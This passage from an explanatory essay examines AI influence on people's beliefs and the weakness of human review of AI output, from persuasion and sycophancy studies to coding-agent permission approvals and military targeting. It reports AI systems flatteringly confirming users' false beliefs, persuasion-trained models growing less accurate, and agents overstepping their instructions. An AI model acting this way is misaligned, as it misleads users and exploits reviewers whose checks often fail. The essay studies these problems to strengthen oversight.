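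Warning participants about the assistant's bias, before or after the task, did not change its effect. This is a problem for a common test of manipulation, under which an influence is manipulative only if it would stop working once the person knew about it. By that test, the biased assistant did not manipulate anyone, even though most participants did not notice the bias or its effect on them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, three studies covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51% increase would mean that a model that had moved opinion by 4 points would move it by about 6. Both methods increased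 persuasiveness more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Wherever the methods made a model more persuasive, they made it less accurate. This is what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since the objective did not include truth and the optimisation reduced accuracy to gain persuasiveness.

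Other results suggest weaker or less reliable effects. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that the models' persuasiveness depends on how they are used, and that single messages from simpler models are likely to persuade less than a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation corrected misconceptions, but a short message that the model was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28% smaller. So some warnings do work, though most of the effect remained here too. The result may differ from Cornell's because the message appealed to party loyalty, or because people expect an argument from a chatbot but not from autocomplete.

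An assistant can also influence what people write without changing their opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated online political conversation an AI that suggested how to phrase messages. The partner found the conversation better, and both became more willing to let opponents have their say, but neither changed position on policy. This assistant was meant to improve the conversation, which suggests that the Cornell effect came from the slant in the suggestions and would not follow from every suggestion.

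### People who hand over their judgement

Experiments assign people to an AI with a known slant. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Changing behaviour or losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that. Deferring to someone else doesn't necessarily count either, as when a patient trusts a good doctor.

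Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated that potential in the rest from none to severe.

| Severe potential for | What it looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives and the police are spying on them | 1 in 1,300 |
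| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a user's romantic messages and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rate of moderate or severe potential was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was less than 1% in those about software development.

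Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,000 showed a user adopting a false belief and apparently acting on it, and about 1 in 5,500 showed someone regretting an action they took with Claude's help. Some of the regretful users had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because people who regret a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

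In most of these conversations, users asked what to do or whether they were right, Claude answered firmly without setting out to change their minds, and they accepted the answer. Distorted beliefs usually developed when a user offered a theory, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Flattering agreement was a much more common cause than invented facts. Neither party would have reached this result alone, so it is a joint failure in a stricter sense than most of the agent accidents.

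Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's verdicts or scripts and regretted it. People who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained on raw ratings would therefore reward the behaviour, because the ratings reflect preferences that the system has already shaped.

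Training does not necessarily pass on users' preference for disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such replies, then used a preference model, the kind of scorer that companies use in training, to choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The scorer did not favour them as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

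The severity ratings need some caution. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a case severe that a person called moderate and still be within one level. The study also covers only one company's product and examines each conversation separately. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Models may have changed, users may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

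### The objection that everything shapes choice

People have always chosen from options that others arranged or suggested. Supermarkets put chocolate by the till, newspapers choose a front page, and friends recommend films. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about new tools back to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. It gives three reasons why AI is different. AI can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic. Companies design it to keep people using it. It also learns about its user while the user gets less practice.

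These reasons are theoretical, with no new data behind them, and each needs some qualification. Advisers and priests have long stood in for other people's judgement, and casinos and television channels were built to hold attention. The last reason, as Margondai and colleagues accept, doesn't apply to a system that remembers nothing about its users. Four features could still make algorithms different in kind, though the case for some is stronger than for others.

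Friends and newspapers lean different ways, so their influences partly cancel out, but millions of people who use the same assistant get the same lean. Wide use also means that problems that are rare per conversation can happen often. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' rate would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But national broadcasters also had large audiences, so the difference between them and assistants is one of degree.

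Personalisation seems to be the feature people fear most, but the evidence that it makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars are convinced tailored messages persuade better, while others dispute that groups respond differently enough for tailoring to help. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. These experiments concern political argument with strangers and didn't test other kinds of personalisation, such as a chatbot agreeing with a lonely man's own theory about his neighbours.

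Shops have also long used feedback, by tracking what sells. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an adaptive system collects data from every interaction and changes its later behaviour without further work by its developers. It can therefore try far more variations than a shopkeeper, and far faster. An outside objective is older still, because every shopkeeper wants customers' money.

The difference in kind, if there is one, comes from combining feedback with an outside objective. A tobacco company that set out to create a taste for cigarettes had to think of the idea, and could leave written evidence of it. An optimiser scored on people's behaviour can arrive at the same strategy by trial and error without anyone proposing or approving it, just as no one decided that Bob should believe in conspiracies. The people it affects will report that they are getting what they want.

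The evidence for this combination is thinner than the evidence for choice shaping in general. In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers wrote the slant themselves, and Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately trained their models to persuade. Those results show what a company or government could do if it wanted to. So far, the evidence that an optimiser would do this unasked comes only from proofs and simulations. Testing it properly would mean following a real platform's users for months, with a comparison group whose recommendations don't learn from them. Platforms are best placed to run that study but have an obvious reason not to publish it.

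## How well people check what AI systems propose

People who have to approve an AI's output should be the most likely to catch its mistakes, because their job is to look for them. Someone using a writing assistant has little reason to be on guard.

In the clinic example, the software misread a letter on page 41 of sixty pages of notes, and a reviewer can fail to catch the error in several ways. Complacency means watching a system less closely after coming to think of it as reliable, and a complacent clinician never opens the notes. A clinician with automation bias reads the letter but still sides with the software. Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a machine has taken over, so the clinician reads the letter but no longer sees what follows from it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also separates commission errors, where a person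 follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from omission errors, where a person fails to act because no system prompted them. All of these failures can leave the same click in the log, but a workload limit might correct complacency without restoring a lost skill.

### Why checking declines

Checking takes effort, and each check prevents fewer mistakes as the software improves. Suppose a check costs an insurer $10 of staff time and catches 80% of wrong recommendations, and each mistake that gets through costs the insurer $200. If the software is wrong in 10% of files, a check saves 0.10 × 0.80 × $200 = $16 on average, so the insurer checks every file and 2% of its decisions are wrong. An upgrade then halves the error rate to 5%. A check now saves only $8, so the insurer stops checking, and 5% of its decisions are wrong. The insurer's cost per file falls from $14 to $10, but claimants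 face two and a half times as many mistakes.

Checkers also pay less attention when errors are rare. An officer who properly checks 20 files a day, using software that errs once in 200 files, will come across a mistake about once every ten working days. Bainbridge's claim that people can watch an uneventful display attentively for only about half an hour suggests that the officer will struggle to keep checking properly.

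Disagreeing with the software also carries a personal risk. If the officer follows a wrong recommendation, many people share the blame, but the officer alone is blamed for a wrong override. Suppose the officer expects three times as much trouble from a wrong override as from a wrong approval. The officer will then overrule the software only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong, and will sign a recommendation that looks 70% likely to be a mistake. Most laboratory studies provide little evidence about this effect, because their volunteers have no manager.

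### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did a task separately and together. The 370 comparisons used different measures, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted them all to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

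People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The losses and gains depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
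| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

One of the pooled studies used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

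Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker reviewer does harm. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI is right with probability p, then

accuracy together = p × (share of its right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of its wrong answers corrected)

Suppose a person corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person improves overall accuracy only if they reject fewer than 11% of its right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to reject fewer than 1.6%, because the AI makes fewer mistakes for them to correct and gives more right answers that they could wrongly reject. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical makes them overrule more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it can easily lower overall accuracy.

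These averages count every error equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but stops a single irreversible deletion may still be worth having, and the pooled scores would not show this.

The AI in those experiments was mostly not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons went into the second figure, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. That loss is larger than in the earlier review, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't prove that the gap is growing. Results were better when the work was divided into separate subtasks, though the analysis can't show that the division caused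 the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also accepted only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models tested were probably well behind those now on sale.

### Following a biased hiring tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had tested their résumés beforehand to make sure they were about equally good. Two of these candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which helped identify participants who weren't reading. Participants chose candidates for one job without help and for three jobs with recommendations that they believed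 came from an AI, though the researchers had set the preferences behind them.

Without AI recommendations, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs picked mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. They did so 90.4% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants picked mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. With milder biases modelled on those of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were only sometimes protected from their influence. When the AI's bias was extreme, these participants' choices moved by an average of 4% if the bias fitted racial stereotypes and 49.3% if it went against them.

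The result is striking, but the experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI. Because the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendations. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates and added another qualified one had automatically chosen a majority from the favoured group. Each participant also saw the extreme bias only once, so they had no chance to notice a pattern across cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people ignore information in front of them, but much better evidence that reviewing one case at a time won't stop a bias that appears only across many cases. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude in their Brookings Institution summary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, which seems right for this kind of bias.

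### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Skill loss is harder to study, because researchers have to observe people after they stop using the AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the season or in the kind of patient examined without the software could explain some of the fall.

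A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
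|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but no lasting gain or loss remained after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

This weakens the case for skill loss but does not overturn it. The trial's margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a small rise to a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, which may mean that they never relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. In Poland, the software was still in routine use when the doctors did their unaided examinations, whereas in Norway it had been removed.

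Evidence on reliance in medicine is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached unaided. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This test would miss an occasional bad case of deference, but the result does suggest that doctors seeing real patients behave differently from volunteers in a simulation.

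### Permission requests from coding agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but nobody knows how many of those requests are dangerous, so the rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones people let through. To measure this, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a practice environment. Partway through, one permission request changed into a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

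Anthropic published these figures to justify making its automated check the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing at stake, so developers guarding their own projects might do better. But the decline within sessions fits the attention explanation well, and Anthropic's interest in the result wouldn't easily account for it.

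The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused just 6 of them. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. At their usual rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so they seem to have noticed mainly the commands that the check also caught.

### Trusting too little

Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a system whose judgement is better than their own. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as a reaction to a single visible failure. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that its user will see it fail at least once in 20 cases. A user who is wrong 15% of the time and stops using the system at that point triples their error rate. People forgive other people's occasional errors more readily, perhaps because a colleague can explain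 what happened.

Too little trust may also explain the results of a trial of 50 doctors described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Doctors with access may have been reluctant to rely on the model, or they may not have known how to question it, since a model's performance depends on how someone presents the case.

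People are likely to trust an AI system too little when they have recently seen it fail, when they consider themselves experts in the task, or when they haven't been taught a skill they need to use it well. They are more likely to trust it too much when it has rarely failed, its answers are hard to check and many cases are waiting. The same person could go from one to the other within a week, so a remedy that only raises or only lowers trust will help just some of the time.

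### Explanations

In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, but in the 2026 review, people gained more from an AI that explained itself. Both findings can hold because an explanation that makes people accept more of everything the AI proposes will raise their scores when the AI is usually right, even if it doesn't help them catch any mistakes. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation helps a reviewer most when it points to something they can check, such as the page where the letter should be.

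### Judging first, and bringing in a second person

A stricter remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Suppose a person is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI in 90, with independent errors and only two possible answers. They will disagree in 26 cases, of which the person will be right in 8 and the AI in 18. Judging first therefore exposes 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes, but the person still has to tell them apart from the 18 cases where the mistake was their own. Someone who always defers to the AI when they disagree will be right 90% of the time, and someone who never does will be right 80% of the time.

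Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, hand these disagreements to someone else. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they differ, a second person decides. With p for a person's accuracy and m for the machine's, the tree is right with probability

pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees, and where only the machine is right and the second person sides with it. For people who are right 80% of the time:

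| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Majority of three people | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| People needed per case in the tree | 1.26 | 1.23 |

The tree beats the AI in the first column but not in the second. When people are 80% accurate, the tree stops being worthwhile on accuracy alone once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time.

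Berger and colleagues also tested the tree on six existing collections of judgements, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. On all six, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also less accurate than the AI alone on all six, because people and AI systems tend to get the same cases wrong.

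The first person answers without seeing the AI's view, so they can't simply approve it. The second person is more open to its influence. In the reanalysis, the second judgement came from someone who had simply looked at the case, but in a real office the tiebreaker would know there was a dispute and might guess which answer was the AI's. Nobody rechecks the cases where the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, which are 2 in 100 in the first column.

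The tree also takes more labour than ordinary review, since someone must work through every case in full. The claims officer's 200 files would take 50 hours for the first judgement and about 13 more for the disputes. An insurer that bought software to avoid reading files won't adopt the tree, but it suits work that already has two readers, such as breast-cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan.

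### Fewer but weightier approvals

If reviewers become less attentive as requests accumulate, asking them less often should help. One way to do this is a sandbox, a sealed-off area where an agent can act freely and needs permission only to reach outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. At that rate, a session with 100 requests would have 16, which would keep the reviewer in the early, more alert part of the session. But even in that part, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so cutting the number of requests without making them more informative leaves most of the problem in place.

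*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules help people stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules stopped 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that reviewed every action stopped 60%.

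The rules did little because people usually put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. People may feel that a request triggered by their own rule is already partly approved. Not every approval was a mistake, however. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as excessive, but 88% of the people who saw every request were happy with it.

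Making each approval more substantial looks more promising than asking for approval less often. Claude Code users push back on whole plans far more often than on single requests, though that doesn't show that they catch the bad ones. What a request shows also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, people had approved everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It concludes that tools should show whether an action is reversible and should not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference,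 because they may only reflect fatigue.

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Human review stops an AI system's error only if the reviewer notices the error, can judge it, has time to do so and is free to refuse the proposal. If each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop about 66% of errors.

The weakest assumption is that reviewers will notice errors. It failed for 86% of Anthropic's testers, and it almost inevitably fails for a bias that no single file reveals. It holds better when errors are common, or when the reviewer is fresh or more skilled at the task than the machine, as in the bird example.

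Whether people can judge an error depends mostly on what they see. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more to answers that are harder to verify, so review tends to be weakest on the questions where an independent opinion would be most useful. More training would not have helped people who saw only a one-line request to run a setup script, because the request did not show what the script contained.

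People often have little time to check what an AI proposes. When Yan's participants had to rule on every action, they spent about eight seconds on each. The claims officer could check a tenth of the files, and an officer approving targets selected by an AI may be under far more pressure. Still, time alone doesn't solve the problem, since the doctors with an hour for up to six cases gained only two points.

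Participants in the hiring and permission studies could reject the AI's proposals without penalty, but they mostly accepted them. The right to override, which some employers and legislators give reviewers, is therefore the condition for effective review that matters least by itself. In a real workplace, even that right can mean little in practice, as Poland's employment advisers found.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a person's refusals will be right. In the hotel-review test, refusals did more harm than good. A defender can reply that preventing a rare disaster is worth a few needless refusals. That is a good reply where the reviewer does catch the disaster and a needless refusal does little harm, but a poor one where a refusal means someone goes weeks without an injection.

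Human review is therefore a safeguard of uncertain strength, though organisations can test it with planted errors. Anthropic reported the lowest published catch rate, but still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. Reviewing one such change, knowing what it could break, is a different task from answering another request in a test after fifty others.

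## A test case: AI in military targeting

People are bad at catching errors when errors are rare and time is short, and the US Army crews who ran Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked under both conditions. A Patriot battery tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and can fire at them without an order. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, two of the eleven Patriot launches in that war shot down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

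A Patriot missile hit the Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person overrides it. Much of the software came from Safeguard, an older programme for stopping intercontinental missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything on radar at that height is hostile, and a single missed warhead could kill millions, so it made sense to bias the software towards firing. Patriot had the same bias, but it operated lower down, among many friendly aircraft. Neither the Patriot crews nor their commanders understood this.

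The Army then tried to take its Patriots off automatic fire by putting the launchers on standby, but it left the software in automatic mode so that the system could keep tracking threats. When a sensor glitch falsely indicated an incoming Scud missile, the battalion's tactical director gave the order to "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that the crew should prepare to fire. The order reconnected the launchers to a computer that was still in automatic mode, and the system fired a missile that killed an F-18 pilot, Nathan White. The director had formal authority over the launch, but his judgement about whether to fire had no effect on it.

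John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also called it a myth that more automation requires less expertise. His conclusion fits the F-18 shootdown best, because a director who knew how the modes worked would have given a different order. Training is less certain to have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because even a well-trained crew would have had to notice the error and stop the launch after a long, uneventful watch, which an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

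Patriot is also tightly coupled for a good reason. An incoming missile leaves very little time to notice, decide and act, and designers can't delay it. The Army tried to loosen the coupling by adding standby as an extra step, but nobody foresaw that one order could undo it.

### From sensor data to a strike

In automatic mode, Patriot comes close to being an autonomous weapon, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines, according to Outlook India, as one that selects and attacks targets on its own after a person activates it. Most of the AI that militaries now use in targeting is decision support, which analyses data and proposes targets but leaves the decision to fire to a person. The difference has little to do with sophistication, since a decades-old air-defence battery can be an autonomous weapon while planning software that includes a modern language model may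 not be.

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it a kill chain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group critical of military AI, divides it into six stages. The table shows what software does at each stage. It draws partly on accounts of the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

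| Stage | What has to happen | What software now does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Satellites, drones, radar and phone intercepts supply raw material | Combines the feeds into one picture |
| Surveillance | Analysts watch a place or a person | Flags changes in images, follows phones, translates messages |
| Identification | Analysts settle what or who is there | Labels objects and people, often with a score |
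| Selection | Planners choose what to strike, in what order and how | Ranks targets, suggests weapons and units, drafts legal justifications |
| Strike | A commander approves and a crew fires | Leaves this to people, unless the weapon is autonomous |
| Assessment | Analysts find out what the strike hit | Helps here too, according to Airwars |

Airwars' hypothetical example shows how much can happen before a person approves a target. Software intercepts a text message and translates it as "launching soon", but the analyst on duty doesn't speak the dialect. Other software rates the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, which meets the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, gets through part of it and confirms the target. If the translation was wrong, the analyst could not have found out in that time. Because critics invented the example,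 it can't show how often this happens.

The difference between the two kinds of system can be small. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India cites a New York Times investigation that found operators had steered the drone to the station and its software had then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks. That assessment came from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. With Ukraine's newest interceptor drones, by contrast, an operator chooses the target and orders the attack before the software takes over.

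### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military has used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings and other infrastructure, and Lavender identifies people. Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which cites the Guardian. This figure is not a count of the people Israel attacked.

In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military, as summarised by Outlook India, says instead that data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike.

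Both accounts could be accurate, since the military's reply is about formal authority and the officers described how they used it. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex can change the outcome when the software has marked a woman, but has almost no effective authority when it has mistaken a male teacher for a fighter. The officers spoke anonymously, though, and their accounts can't show how typical such reviews were.

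Patriot crews had little time because a missile was on its way, but a list of names doesn't require anyone to approve one every 20 seconds. The pace of reviewing Lavender's output was at least partly a choice about staff and the number of targets. The risk of losing the chance to strike someone who moves could explain some short reviews, but not a short review of someone whom the military has been tracking for weeks.

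### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian figures are higher. State media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent, and Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

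The mistake began years earlier. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. An investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg reported that a US analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began.

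Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They said planners entered the school's site into Maven with other candidates, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes with Maven. Some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on Maven too much, and some expected it to flag stale information, though the officials didn't know why. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the error.

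Three people gave CNN a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, staff dismissed a warning they had. If it was another system, some of them may have been expecting Maven to show a warning that the other system had already shown, and only in that case would better warnings help.

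In September a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The Pentagon has not published its own report, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a plan to delay the report until after the elections, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that it was still unreleased. Detailed accounts of what went wrong inside the US military therefore rest largely on unnamed officials.

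For about seven years after the analyst's note, there was ample time to correct the database entry, but no link existed between the person who had noticed the error and the people who chose targets. This is a version of Perrow's problem that those who understand a fault may have no authority over it. Tight coupling explains only the last days before the war, when the order for a huge assault removed the spare time in which somebody might have checked the site again.

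### Did AI cause it?

No official finding settles whether AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the early speculation about AI was wrong. Its sources, former military officials, blame out-of-date information that people had prepared and fed into Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. NDTV notes that public reporting has not established that AI selected the school.

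When asked about the strike at a conference in October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said, "It was a human that decided, and it was helped by AI with targeting" (NDTV, *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*). He qualified his statement that the machine had not made the decision with "I believe", and he was not speaking for the Pentagon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

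These statements address who approved the strike, which hardly anyone disputes. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked a more useful question: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" An officer who refused to approve the strike would have saved the school. But if the officer saw only an entry for a Revolutionary Guard site, they had no reason to refuse, and refusing targets at random would be no safeguard. The database entry probably had the most influence, since correcting it would have taken the school off the target list no matter who was approving strikes.

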